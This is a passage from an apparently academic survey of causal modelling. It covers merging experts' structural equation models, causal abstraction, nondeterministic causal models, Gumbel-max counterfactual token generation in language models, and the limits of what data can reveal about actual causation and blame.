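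Alrajeh and colleagues prove that the merged model is acyclic, and that every causal formula about one expert's endogenous variables has the same truth value after merging. If the experts use different exogenous variables, the result holds when the variables they do not share have agreed default values. So a value of δ that an investigator calculates in one expert's model is still correct in the merged model, provided the probabilities over contexts are the same. The investigator can also use the merged model to answer new questions, such as what would happen if someone intervened on one variable from each expert's model.

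Merging can add a missing variable to a model but not a missing value to a variable. It therefore does not solve the swerving problem, where A has two values in one model and three in the other.

Alrajeh and colleagues say that their method satisfies all of the 2014 conditions except neutrality, which they consider unreasonable. But it does so in large part because it does not merge incompatible models, such as the three diagrams that formed a cycle, whereas Bradley, Dietrich and List required a rule that accepts every input.

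Some models are only partly compatible. In an example about radicalisation in American prisons, two experts agree that disorder in a prison contributes to radicalisation, but one attributes disorder to corruption, lax management and prisoners' freedom to roam, and the other to overcrowding, deprivation and the use of inmates to keep order. They may not disagree, since each may have looked at different factors. In a merged model, disorder would have six parents, but neither expert has said what happens when the other's factors depart from their usual values. Alrajeh and colleagues leave those parts of the equation blank. A formula counts as true only if it is true however one fills in the blanks, and it may be neither true nor false. Treating swerving in model 1 the same way would give a blameworthiness range of 0.4 to 1 instead of a single number.

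### Probabilities for merged models

When some of the experts' models are incompatible, the policymaker needs probabilities. Alrajeh and colleagues start with the policymaker's confidence in each expert and treat these confidence levels as independent. For each group of experts, they calculate the probability that all its members are right and the other experts are wrong. They then discard groups with incompatible models and rescale the remaining probabilities.

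Their example concerns a famine. Expert 1 thinks that political conflict causes famine only by reducing crop yields. Expert 2 thinks that conflict also causes famine directly. Expert 3 agrees with expert 2 and adds that government corruption causes conflict. The policymaker's confidence in the three experts is 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5 respectively. Only experts 2 and 3 have compatible models, and merging the two gives expert 3's model.

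| Who is right | Weight | Probability after rescaling | Resulting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 only | 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.08 | 0.14 | Expert 1's |
| Expert 2 only | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.18 | 0.32 | Expert 2's |
| Expert 3 only | 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.12 | 0.21 | Expert 3's |
| Experts 2 and 3 | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.18 | 0.32 | Expert 3's |

The resulting models still have different signatures, because only expert 3's model has a variable for corruption. Suppose that ending corruption would prevent famine in that model. Alrajeh and colleagues calculate the probability that a policy works by adding up the probabilities of the models in which it works, which here gives 0.30/0.56, or about 0.54. This counts ending corruption as achieving nothing in the other models, just as the second row of the driving table does with swerving. Using only the models with a variable for corruption would give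 a probability of 1.

### Experts who looked at different things

A missing arrow from X to Y can mean that an expert tested X and found no effect on Y, or that the expert never considered X. Friedenberg and Halpern (2018), in *Combining the Causal Judgments of Experts with Possibly Different Focus Areas*, distinguish these cases by adding a focus function G to each model. For each variable C, G(C) is the set of variables that the expert considered as possible influences on C. This set must include the parents of C, but it can also include variables that turned out not to affect C.

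In their main example, two scientists study a chemical reaction that needs enough of two reactants, A and B. The first scientist studied the reaction and found that it occurs when A + B is at least 9 in freezing conditions, 5 in cool and 4 in hot. The second studied how B forms and found that freezing adds 2 units to the usual amount. The second scientist did not consider temperature when studying the reaction, and reports a threshold of 5.

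Without the focus function, these models are incompatible, because temperature seems to have no effect on the reaction in the second scientist's model. Friedenberg and Halpern instead ask whether one model can explain the other's findings about C. M1 can explain M2 with respect to C if C has the same range in both, G2(C) is a subset of G1(C), and M1 can reproduce every value M2 gives C. That is, for every context of M2 and every setting of the variables in G2(C), some context of M1 gives C the same value under the same setting.

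The first scientist's model can explain the second's findings about the reaction, because the threshold is 5 in cool conditions. The second scientist's model can explain the first's findings about B, which would be correct if it were not freezing. The merged model therefore takes the reaction equation from the first scientist and the one for B from the second.

Suppose it is freezing, and that there would be 3 units of each reactant without the effect of the cold. The second scientist's model gives B = 5 and A + B = 8, so it predicts a reaction. The merged model also gives a total of 8, but its threshold is 9, so it predicts no reaction. This kind of merging can reverse some of an expert's predictions, which the method of Alrajeh and colleagues never does. It can also change values of δ from a single expert's model.

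Friedenberg and Halpern identify two ways such a merge can fail. The merged model may contain a cycle, for example if one expert draws A → B and C → D and the other draws B → C and D → A. It may also be unable to reproduce both experts' findings. Suppose one expert's equations allow C = 1 only when A and B differ, and the other's make A and B both copy D. The merged model can then never produce C = 1. Friedenberg and Halpern treat this second pair of models as incompatible and recommend more experiments.

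An explanation can also rely too much on coincidence. Suppose one expert finds that C is the sum of three variables, while another says that C equals a different variable, D. The second model can explain every result of the first, but only if D happened to have exactly the right value each time. Friedenberg and Halpern measure this by counting the contexts an explanation needs, and a decision-maker can refuse to combine models when the number is too high.

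### Maps between detailed and coarse models

Experts may also describe the same thing at different levels of detail, so that one variable in a coarse model stands for many in a detailed one. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of total cholesterol. Studies once disagreed about whether raising it increased or reduced heart disease. The explanation used in the paper is that total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which is harmful, and HDL, which is protective, so two diets can raise the total by the same amount and have opposite effects. Raising total cholesterol is therefore not a single intervention with a definite result.

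Rubenstein and colleagues relate two models with a function τ from detailed states to coarse states and a function ω from detailed interventions to coarse ones. The coarse model is an *exact transformation* of the detailed one if intervening in the detailed model and then applying τ always gives the same probabilities as translating the intervention with ω and carrying it out in the coarse model. ω must also preserve order, so that adding an intervention in the detailed model never requires undoing one in the coarse model.

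A small example with averages shows when this works. Two heaters warm two rooms. Each unit of power from heater 1 adds 1 degree to room 1 and 3 degrees to room 2. Each unit from heater 2 adds 2 degrees to each room. Let τ replace the two power settings with their average and the two temperature rises with their average.

| Power of heaters 1 and 2 | Average power | Rise in rooms 1 and 2 | Average rise |
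|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 0 | 2 | 4, 12 | 8 |
| 2, 2 | 2 | 6, 10 | 8 |
| 1, 3 | 2 | 7, 9 | 8 |

The coarse equation is "average rise = 4 × average power", and it holds however the power is divided between the heaters, because a unit from either heater adds 4 degrees in total. For n causes and m effects, where each cause has a total effect of a, Beckers and Halpern's *Abstracting Causal Models* gives the general coefficient as a × n/m. Rubenstein and colleagues printed it as a/m in their theorem, which would give 2 here instead of 4.

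Now suppose heater 2 adds only 1 degree to room 2. Settings of 4 and 0 still give an average rise of 8, but settings of 0 and 4 give 6. Average power is 2 in both cases, so no coarse equation is correct. Average power is therefore a bad variable for the same reason as total cholesterol.

Beckers and Halpern argue that exact transformations are too easy to obtain. If the models allow no interventions and each has only one context with positive probability, any two models, even unrelated ones, are exact transformations of each other. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) gives another example, in which the transformation remains exact although a causal relationship has disappeared from the coarse model. Beckers and Halpern define a stricter relation, τ-abstraction, which requires the two routes to agree in every context, not merely on average. It also requires τ to reach every coarse state, and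 ω is derived from τ instead of being chosen by the modeller.

They expect constructive abstraction to be the most useful version. It divides the detailed variables into clusters, one for each coarse variable, though some detailed variables may be left out of the coarse model. An abstraction is *strong* if every coarse intervention has a detailed counterpart, and they conjectured that, under minor technical conditions, every strong abstraction is constructive. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) describes strong abstractions that are not constructive. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) extends the approach to maps that are only roughly correct.

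Even with a good map from a detailed model to a coarse one, some interventions on the detailed model have no counterpart in the coarse one. Beckers and Halpern give an example with 99 voters in three groups of 33, where the coarse model records only each group's total. Setting one person's vote does not determine the group's total, so it does not correspond to any intervention on the coarse model.

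In the driving example, a map from model 2 to model 1 would have to send "swerve" to "continue" or "brake", but swerving avoids the crash and the other two do not. The map works only if the modeller excludes swerving from model 2, which is the first treatment in the driving table. The two models differ in what the car could have done, and no map between them can resolve that difference.

Maps of this kind matter for any method that takes its variables as given. The essay *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?* makes this point about Kenton and colleagues' algorithm for finding agents. The algorithm requires interventions on convenient high-level variables, and the results are meaningful only if those variables correspond consistently to the underlying computation.

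### Whether verdicts about actual causes survive

Merging preserves the truth of formulas but, like any conservative extension, it can add witnesses for AC2 and so change which events count as actual causes.

Under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, if a single event is a cause in one expert's model, it is still a cause in the merged model. The witness from the expert's model uses only that expert's variables, so the formula in AC2 is still true, and a single event always satisfies AC3. Halpern found the opposite pattern when he ranked worlds by normality, where "not a cause" was the safer finding to carry over. His ranking rules out witnesses that depart from the equations of new variables, while the definition without the ranking allows them.

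Other verdicts can change in either direction. When the three-variable rock-throwing model is merged with the five-variable one, Suzy's throw goes from being part of a cause to being a full cause, and Billy's throw stops being part of any cause.

A merged model can contain a full cause that neither expert's model contains. Suppose there are two bottles, each child throws a rock at both, and an alarm rings if at least one bottle breaks. Suzy's rocks arrive first at both bottles. One expert watched the left bottle and has a model with variables for whose rock hit it, but knows only that the right bottle breaks if either child throws. A second expert has these details for the right bottle but not the left.

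In the first witness's model, suppose Suzy does not throw and Billy's rock is held at not hitting the left bottle. The left bottle survives, but the right one still breaks and the alarm rings, so Suzy's throw is only part of a cause, together with Billy's. The same is true in the second witness's model. In the merged model, both of Billy's rocks can be held at not hitting. Neither bottle then breaks without Suzy's throw, so her throw is a full cause of the alarm and Billy's is not part of any cause. An investigator who averaged the two witnesses' verdicts would instead give the children equal responsibility.

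Alrajeh and colleagues avoid this problem by focusing on what a policymaker needs to know, which is what would change an outcome, not what caused it. They look for a set of changes that would prevent the outcome when no smaller set would. This test involves only the changed variables and the outcome, so its results still hold after merging. In the single-bottle example, stopping Suzy alone does not save the bottle but stopping both children does, whether or not the model includes variables for the hits.

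Abstraction fails to preserve causes for a related reason. The three-variable rock-throwing model is a τ-abstraction of the five-variable one if interventions are allowed only on the throws and the bottle. But the intervention that makes Suzy's throw a cause, its witness, is ST ← 0, BH ← 0. The three-variable model has no BH, so the map turns this into ST ← 0. The bottle survives under the full intervention in the five-variable model, but Billy's throw breaks it under ST ← 0 in the three-variable model.

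Grouping variables can also create causes. Suppose two of the three voting groups unanimously support a proposition and the other unanimously opposes it, so that it passes by 66 votes to 33. In the detailed model, any 17 supporters' votes together are a cause, because switching them would leave only 49 of the 99 votes in favor. Each supporter's degree of responsibility is 1/17. In the coarse model, the first group's total is a cause by itself, with responsibility 1, because changing it to 0 would defeat the proposition. Yet that group's 33 individual votes together are not a cause in the detailed model, because 17 of them would be enough and AC3 requires a cause to be minimal.

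Beckers and Halpern left applying actual causation across models to future work. Later research on verification shows that some verdicts transfer between models if the search is designed for it. *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality using Abstraction-Refinement* (2024) starts from a definition of the form "there exist runs of the system such that, for all others, ...". For the "there exist" part, the method searches only a subset of the system's real behaviours, so any run it finds is real. For the "for all" part, it checks a set that includes all the real behaviours and others besides, so a condition that holds throughout the set also holds in the system. If the method finds no cause, it refines its coarse model of the system and searches again.

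*Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems* (2025) extends the method to systems involving chance and proves that any cause the extended method finds is an actual cause in the detailed system. In one example, the first coarse model yields no cause, so the method splits one of its states into three. The 2024 method is incomplete (it can miss causes), so finding a cause is stronger evidence than failing to find one, as with merging under the modified definition.

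### Variables nobody has thought of

Combining all the signatures into one loses information even when somebody knows every variable. An equation that leaves out a variable implies that the variable has no effect, which the original model may not have implied. In the cobra example, the governor's equations would be the same whether he had never considered breeding or had considered it and dismissed it.

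Friedenberg and Halpern's method can separate the two cases. Suppose the villagers know that the snake population depends on hunting and breeding, and that people breed snakes when there is a bounty. If the governor considered only hunting, the villagers' model can explain everything in his, because nobody bred snakes without a bounty. The merged model then uses the villagers' equation. But suppose the governor also considered whether the bounty could affect the snakes other than through hunting, and decided it could not. Then the two models are incompatible, because with a bounty and hunting, his predicts a snake population of 0 and the villagers' predicts 2.

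This requires somebody to know about breeding. Combining all the signatures cannot add a variable that nobody has thought of. Including a spare variable, N, for whatever everyone has missed would not solve this, because the verdict would depend on how N enters the equations. In the forest-fire example, an added variable for "match and no lightning" made the lightning a full cause and excluded the match, and one for "lightning and no match" would do the reverse. Both versions agree with the original model on every formula that does not mention N, so experiments on the lightning, the match and the fire could not favour either one. Nobody could experiment on N without first knowing what it stood for.

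For agents who suspect that they have overlooked something, Halpern and colleagues use the probability ξ(*a*) that an action *a* produces a surprise, and a single value v\* for surprises, instead of a spare variable. Leaving out later periods, the value of an action is

ξ(*a*) × v\* + (1 − ξ(*a*)) × (expected utility of *a* under the known models)

Suppose the governor expects a utility of −1 from a full bounty and −2 from doing nothing, and thinks neither could surprise him. A trial in one village has an expected utility of −1.5 under his known models, but he thinks it has a 0.4 chance of surprising him and sets v\* at 0. The trial is then worth 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × (−1.5) = −0.9, so he prefers it to the full bounty.

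This helps him decide what to do, but it is not enough for judging blame, because the value v\* does not show whether a surprise would mean more snakes. If the trial cannot increase the snake population under any of the known models, the probability that it does could still be anything from 0 to 0.4, so δ is known only to within a range.

Chockler and Halpern judge an ignorant doctor by the beliefs the doctor should have had. This method works only if the missing variable was available to someone. The governor could have asked the villagers, so it is fair to judge him by a model that includes breeding. If nobody could have told him, an investigator can still add the variable afterwards and find out what caused the harm, but can't calculate the governor's degree of blame without an earlier set of beliefs about that variable.

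## The view that deterministic equations should be given up

Modellers also add variables to deal with chance. A deterministic equation returns one value for each setting of a variable's parents, so the context fixes everything else. If a process could have turned out in several ways, the modeller needs an exogenous variable whose value determines which outcome occurs. Beckers thinks this requirement is a mistake and that an equation should be able to return several values.

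*Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2024) describes a patient who will die without treatment and may recover with it. She gets no treatment and dies. A deterministic model needs an exogenous variable for whether the treatment would have worked on her, and this variable must have an actual value even though nobody treated her. The model therefore implies either that she would certainly have recovered or that she would certainly have died. Beckers calls this the uniqueness property, meaning that each intervention has exactly one result given the actual values of all the variables. Lewis rejected the property in 1973, and the statisticians Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn doubt that such fixed but unobserved outcomes exist.

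Someone who gives up uniqueness can still believe the world is deterministic. Beckers argues that the facts that determine an outcome may not divide neatly into variables connected to it by a stable function.

### Equations that return several values

Beckers keeps the signature (U, V, R) and changes the equations. The equation for a variable now gives a non-empty set of possible values for each setting of its parents. A deterministic equation is the special case in which every set has one member. With X = 1 for treatment and Y = 1 for recovery, the patient's equation is:

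- Y ∈ {0} if X = 0
- Y ∈ {0, 1} if X = 1

Since the context no longer determines what happens, a causal setting has three parts, (M, u, v), where v gives the actual values of the endogenous variables. Evaluating a counterfactual takes three steps:

1. Update the equations with what happened. For the actual values of its parents, each equation now returns only the actual value. Its sets for other parent values stay as they were. Beckers calls the result the actualized refinement.
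2. Intervene as before, by replacing the variable's equation with a constant.
3. Find all the solutions.

The formula [X ← x]φ is true if φ holds in every solution, and ⟨X ← x⟩φ is true if φ holds in at least one. For the untreated patient, the first step changes nothing, because the equation returns a single value for X = 0. After X ← 1 there are two solutions, so ⟨X ← 1⟩(Y = 1) and ⟨X ← 1⟩(Y = 0) are both true, which means that with treatment she might have recovered and might also have died.

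If she had instead received the treatment and recovered, the first step would reduce the set for X = 1 to {1}, and [X ← 1](Y = 1) would be true. Without that step, setting the treatment to the value it already had could undo her recovery.

Beckers also makes the arrows part of the model, because the sets do not always determine them. Suppose a patient can take one of two drugs, each of which sometimes works, so Y ∈ {0, 1} for both. She takes the first and does not recover. If the model has an arrow from the drug to recovery, she might have recovered with the second drug, because the outcome would have been determined anew. If it has no such arrow, she would still not have recovered, because the outcome does not depend on the drug. The two models have the same signature and allow the same results under every intervention, but they imply different counterfactual outcomes, so someone unsure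 which model is right is unsure whether the arrow exists.

### Causation by removing arrows

*Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) defines actual causation using these models. There, Y = y *counterfactually depends* on X = x if both occurred and ⟨X ← x′⟩(Y ≠ y) is true for some alternative x′. This last condition requires only that Y might have been different if X had been set to x′.

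In a deterministic model this is the but-for test, which Suzy's throw fails. Halpern and Pearl respond by holding variables at their actual values, whereas Beckers removes arrows. If he removes the arrow from Z to Y, the new equation for Y allows every value that the old one could have given for some value of Z, so what Z used to determine is left to chance.

He calls the result a structural simplification. Removing an arrow must leave no other path between the two variables, destroy no existing counterfactual dependence, and create as little new dependence as possible. X = x is an actual cause of Y = y if Y = y counterfactually depends on X = x in a model simplified this way.

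In the five-variable rock-throwing model, Beckers removes the arrow from BH (Billy's rock hits) to BS (the bottle shatters). The equation for BS becomes:

- BS = 1 if SH = 1
- BS ∈ {0, 1} if SH = 0

If Suzy had not thrown, her rock would not have hit and the bottle might have survived, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because its only route to the bottle went through BH. The arrow from SH to BS has to stay because SH would still affect BS through BH.

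Beckers defends judging causation by a model with an arrow missing. He argues that investigators rarely know that their model is exactly right, since it is the simplest one that fits their experiments so far. A simplified model allows everything the original allows and more, so it could still be correct if a later experiment gave a surprising result, although it becomes less plausible with each arrow removed. He prefers this argument to intuitions about examples, but his new definition gives almost the same verdicts as his earlier one, counterfactual NESS.

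All the simplified models have the same signature as the original, so the definition itself varies the equations while keeping the variables fixed. It is also limited by those variables. In the three-variable model, the two throws must still have the same causal status, whichever arrows can be removed.

### From sets to probabilities

*Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (Beckers, 2025) gives each variable a probability distribution for every setting of its parents. The first step of the procedure now assigns probability 1 to each variable's actual value given its parents' actual values, and leaves the other distributions unchanged.

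Suppose drug A cures 40 per cent of patients and drug B cures 50 per cent. A patient takes A and recovers. Her recovery is no evidence about what B would have done, so the probability that B would have failed is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Deterministic models that fit both cure rates can give any value from 0 to 1 for this probability.

Judea Pearl, who developed the standard theory, assumes that one of those deterministic models is the true one, even if nobody can tell which. Beckers argues that there may be no such model with realistic variables. Suppose U has three possible values, 1, 2 and 3, which cannot be divided further, and Y = U. Instead of U, a modeller records Z, which is 1 if U = 1 and 0 otherwise. When Z = 0, Y may be 2 or 3. Adding a variable W that separates these two cases would restore determinism, but Beckers requires every combination of values to be a real possibility. W would therefore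 also have to divide the case U = 1 in two, which is impossible because that value is indivisible.

A determinist can reply that the modeller should have used U instead of Z. That substitution changes the signature, and Beckers objects that nobody has a non-question-begging criterion for choosing variables.

However, Beckers's own version relies on a strong assumption about the signature, which is that its variables are causally complete. This means that the exogenous variables screen off the endogenous ones from all their other causes. If the signature leaves out a shared influence, such as the merchant's reputation in the fraud example, his method gives the wrong answer in the same way as assuming independent selectors. He proves that his method gives the same probabilities as Galhotra and Halpern's approach for counterfactuals about a single intervention. He thinks completeness is most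 realistic for systems that people have built, including AI systems.

### Sampling in language models

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampler draws one. At a temperature of zero, the output is at least approximately a function of the prompt. At higher temperatures, the same prompt can produce different outputs, so to say what the model would have written if the prompt had been different, we have to decide whether to keep the same random draw or make a new one.

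Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, and Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, independently chose to keep the same draw. Both use the Gumbel-max method, which selects the token t with the highest score

ln P(t) + U_t

Here P(t) is the token's probability, and the U_t are independent noise values from the Gumbel distribution, a standard model for the largest of many random quantities. Each token is then chosen with probability exactly P(t). The noise values are exogenous variables, and once they are fixed, the prompt determines the output. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that if the noise values are independent and all come from one distribution, only the Gumbel distribution reproduces the model's probabilities.

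Suppose the shopping agent chooses a payment method by sampling one of three tokens. The last two columns show what would have happened if the prompt had been different and the noise the same.

| Token | Original probability | Noise | Original score | New probability | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| card | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.59 | 0.6 | −0.41 |
| voucher | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.00 | 0.3 | 0.00 |
| invoice | 0.2 | 0.4 | −1.21 | 0.1 | −1.90 |

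The agent chooses "voucher" both times. If the new prompt had lowered the probability of "voucher" to 0.1 and raised that of "card" to 0.8, the agent would have chosen "card".

Chatzi and colleagues store the state of the random number generator so that they can recreate the noise exactly. Ravfogel and colleagues infer from the observed text what the noise could have been. If we know only that the agent chose "voucher", averaging over all the noise values that fit this choice gives probabilities of 0.91 for "voucher", 0.09 for "card" and 0 for "invoice" under the new prompt. "Invoice" gets 0 because of a property called counterfactual stability, which means that another token can replace the actual one only if its probability has grown by a larger factor than the actual token's. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that the method always favours the observed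 token, whose probability here goes from 0.3 to 0.91.

### The dispute over fixed noise

Beckers (2025) objects in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* that the Gumbel-max method describes a language model neither literally nor as people intend it. Literally, the model runs on a deterministic machine, whose random numbers may come from something like the time of day. The answer to "What if the prompt had been different?" could then change if we added "and it had been Wednesday". As people intend the model, the draw is random, and how the computer makes it is irrelevant. The method includes the details of a sampler in the causal model, but also assumes that developers can replace the sampler without changing the language model.

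Beckers represents each token as a nondeterministic variable whose parents are the whole prompt and all the earlier tokens. If the prompt changes, no later token has the same parent values as before, so none of the actual token values carry over. What the model would have written is then whatever it writes when run on the new prompt. Anyone with access to the model can run it, even if the sampler is secret. The result does not extend to systems in which each state depends only on the one before, because a later state may again have its actual parent values.

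A different sampler shows how much depends on such details. It lists the tokens in a fixed order, draws a number between 0 and 1, and goes down the list until the total probability exceeds the number. If the order is card, voucher, invoice, the agent's choice of "voucher" came from a number between 0.5 and 0.8. Under the new prompt, a number between 0.5 and 0.6 gives "card", and the rest still give "voucher". A different order gives different results:

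| Method, given that the agent chose "voucher" | card | voucher | invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max with the same noise | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0 |
| List sampler with the same number, "card" first | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 |
| List sampler with the same number, "voucher" first | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| New draw | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| New draw from the stable tokens only | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |

All these methods agree about the model's observable behaviour on both prompts. The last row imposes counterfactual stability directly, using Beckers's method of excluding the tokens that stability forbids and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. Gumbel-max gives "voucher" a much higher probability than stability requires, and the excess comes only from the choice of noise. Stability is also not always desirable. Someone explaining an output often looks for a small change to the prompt that would have produced a very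 different output, and stability makes such changes harder to find.

The best reply on behalf of fixed noise is that, without it, words that have no influence on the model can count as causes. Suppose the new prompt has one extra word that leaves all three probabilities unchanged. With the same noise, the agent certainly chooses "voucher" again, but with a new draw it chooses something else with probability 0.7. Beckers's definition of counterfactual dependence requires only that the output might have been different, so every word of the prompt would be a cause of almost every token sampled after it. This would not help an investigator find out which instruction led the agent to pay by voucher.

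The noise can also be real, as when Chatzi and colleagues build the sampler into the system and record its state. The Gumbel-max equation is then literally true of that system. Beckers's objection is stronger against inferring Gumbel noise from text that another sampler may have produced. Ravfogel and colleagues defend using Gumbel noise mainly by precedent, since researchers on decision-making have long modelled a choice as the option with the highest noisy score.

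In one experiment, they edited GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, to place the Louvre in Rome, then used the same noise to regenerate 75 sentences that had placed it in Paris. Only 54.6 per cent of the new sentences mentioned Rome, and many changed in other ways too. In one sentence, the museum's founding date changed from 1308 to 1108. If they had drawn new noise, some of these differences could have been due to chance.

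Chatzi and colleagues had a Llama 3 model invent census records for 114 people. The men and women had the same median income. But when they changed a person's sex and kept the sampling noise fixed, most men's incomes stayed the same or fell, and most women's stayed the same or rose. Sampling with new noise could also reveal an average effect like this, given enough samples. Fixed noise is needed only for claims about what a particular person's income would have been.

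The dispute does not affect Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's δ, which compares the probabilities of an outcome under two actions regardless of how the two results are linked. If a developer chose the original prompt over the new one, δ for payment by voucher is 0.3 − 0.3 = 0 in every row of the table. Degree of blame, however, depends on the link because it uses actual causation.

### Causes without equations

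Halpern and Pass go further and define actual causation without any equations. They need only a set of possible states and a rule for which counterfactuals are true in each. In Lewis's version, "if A were true, B would be true" means that B is true in all the closest states where A is true. A is an actual cause of B if:

- AC1′. A and B are both true.
- AC2′. There is a true formula C such that if A were false and C were true, B would be false.
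- AC3′. No weaker formula than A satisfies AC2′.

C replaces the variables that the modified Halpern-Pearl definition holds at their actual values. If C can only be a conjunction of claims such as BH = 0, the two definitions agree in causal models. Allowing every formula as C would make the definition trivial. For example, "Billy threw or the bottle survived" is true because Billy threw. If he had not thrown and the formula were still true, the bottle would have survived, so his throw would pass AC2′. Any other event would pass AC2′ with a formula of the same form.

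Without equations, causes can be disjunctions or beliefs as well as values of variables. Whether something counts as a cause can also depend on what would realistically have happened. Suppose Bob runs away from a bomb that he could have defused by entering a 100-digit code. The modified Halpern-Pearl definition counts his running away as a cause of the explosion, since he could have entered the right code instead. If causes can only be conjunctions, Halpern and Pass's definition counts his running away as a cause if he knew the code, but not if he would have entered a wrong one.

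Their definition also allows backtracking counterfactuals, in which upstream facts may differ while the causal laws stay the same. An intervention that stops Billy from throwing leaves the context unchanged. In a backtracking counterfactual, he doesn't throw because something earlier was different. Suppose that in the closest state where he doesn't throw, U = 00, so neither child throws. All the equations still hold there and the bottle survives, so Billy's throw counts as a cause. To exclude backtracking, an investigator can require C to include the actual context, U = 11.

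AC2′ requires that the outcome would have been different, whereas Beckers requires only that it might have been, so they give opposite answers for sampled output. Suppose the agent chose "voucher", and that under any other prompt the states in which it chooses "card", "voucher" and "invoice" are equally close to the actual one. It is then false that the agent would not have chosen "voucher", so the prompt is not a cause of that choice according to Halpern and Pass. According to Beckers it is a cause, because the agent might have chosen something else. Neither test depends on how likely a different choice was.

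Halpern and Pass still require a signature, because their language must contain primitive events, which are statements such as ST = 1 that give a variable a value. If the signature has no SH or BH, then C cannot contain BH = 0, and the definition cannot distinguish Suzy's throw from Billy's.

### How much of the assumption remains

Each proposal changes a different part of the standard framework:

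| Proposal | What it gives up | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Nondeterministic models | Single-valued equations, and exogenous variables that only pick a result | One signature for all the models |
| Gumbel-max | Nothing, but it adds a noise variable for each token at each position | Deterministic equations and one signature |
| Halpern and Pass | The need for equations, and the rule that upstream facts stay fixed | One list of variables and values |

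Allowing nondeterministic models also increases the number of equations an epistemic state has to cover. An investigator could consider set-valued equations for the customer's rejection of an order as well as the 16 deterministic ones. There are 3⁴ = 81 possible equations in all, because an equation can return {0}, {1} or {0, 1} for each of the four combinations of errors.

Nondeterministic equations do not remove the need to represent uncertainty about which equation is correct. An equation that returns {0, 1} when there is exactly one error suits a customer who decides on a whim, but not one who follows a fixed rule that the investigator has yet to discover. To model the customer with a fixed rule, the investigator still needs two deterministic equations, with a probability for each.

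None of the three proposals helps when models differ in which variables or values they include. In the driving example, a nondeterministic equation could represent that braking might or might not have prevented the crash, but it could not add swerving to the model that lacks it.

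## Whether records of decisions can determine the equations

Investigators who agree on the variables and their possible values still need the equations, which data can sometimes determine. In the case of the two errors and the failed order, one more order with only the wrong item would show whether a single error is enough to make an order fail. But some sets of equations predict the same results for every possible experiment and still imply different causes for the same outcome.

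### Two models that no experiment can separate

Suppose the shopping agent's developers toss a coin for each order to decide whether the agent emails the customer a reminder to check the goods. Let X = 1 if the agent sends the email, and Y = 1 if the customer returns the order. After thousands of orders, the developers find that half the customers return their orders, with or without an email. Two models fit this result, each with an exogenous variable U that is equally likely to be 0 or 1:

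- Y = U. Half the customers return the order whatever the agent does, and the other half keep it.
- Y = X xor U, where "xor" gives 1 if exactly one of X and U is 1. Half the customers (those with U = 0) return the order only if they get an email, and the other half only if they don't.

| Model | U | Y if X ← 0 | Y if X ← 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y = U | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Y = U | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Y = X xor U | 0 | 0 | 1 |
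| Y = X xor U | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In both models, the probability of a return is 1/2 with or without an email. The models therefore assign the same probabilities to all the records and to the results of every experiment that sets X.

Suppose one customer gets an email and returns the order, so X = 1 and Y = 1. If Y = U, then U must be 1, and the customer would have returned the order anyway. If Y = X xor U, then U must be 0, and the customer would have kept the order without the email. The email is a cause of the return only in the second model.

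Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's δ is 0 in both models, because the email does not change the probability of a return. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame for sending the email is 0 in the first model and 1/2 in the second. More orders would not help the developers choose between 0 and 1/2. The experiment cannot even show whether Y depends on X.

In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) sort causal questions into three levels. The first is association, as in what we can infer about a disease from a symptom. The second is intervention, as in whether taking an aspirin will cure a headache. The third is the counterfactual, as in whether it was the aspirin that stopped the headache. Actual causation belongs to the third level, because it depends on what would have happened in a case where we already know what did happen.

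Answers at a higher level determine those at lower levels. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) describes moving down the levels as a kind of projection, which loses information. Bareinboim and colleagues prove the causal hierarchy theorem, which states that for almost all causal models this information cannot be recovered from the lower level. The email models are an example of the gap between the second level and the third.

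An ordinary log of decisions usually provides information only at the first level. The developers obtained second-level information by tossing a coin, but most agents choose their actions for reasons that may also affect the outcome. Johnston, Ong and Williamson (2025), in *Decision making, symmetry and structure*, give the example of a science-fiction writer who has data showing that romance novels sell better. The data record how a bookseller classified each book, but the writer can only decide to *try* to write a romance, which may turn out badly.

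Johnston and colleagues look for conditions under which a decision maker may treat an option as an intervention. One is "precedent", which means that people have already tried every option the decision maker has, in all the relevant circumstances, and that the data include the results. Precedent alone is not enough, because their proof also requires a particular statistical independence in the data and assumes that separate causal mechanisms are not finely tuned to one another.

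### How far data can narrow the answer

Data that do not determine a probability may still limit it. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper first published in 2000, study three quantities for a cause X and an outcome Y that each either occur or don't:

- The probability of necessity (PN) is the probability that Y would not have occurred without X, given that both occurred.
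- The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the probability that X would have produced Y, given that neither occurred.
- The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is the probability that Y would occur with X and would not occur without it.

Let a be the probability of Y when someone sets X to 1, and b its probability when someone sets X to 0. Experiments reveal both, and Tian and Pearl prove that

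max(0, a − b) ≤ PNS ≤ min(a, 1 − b)

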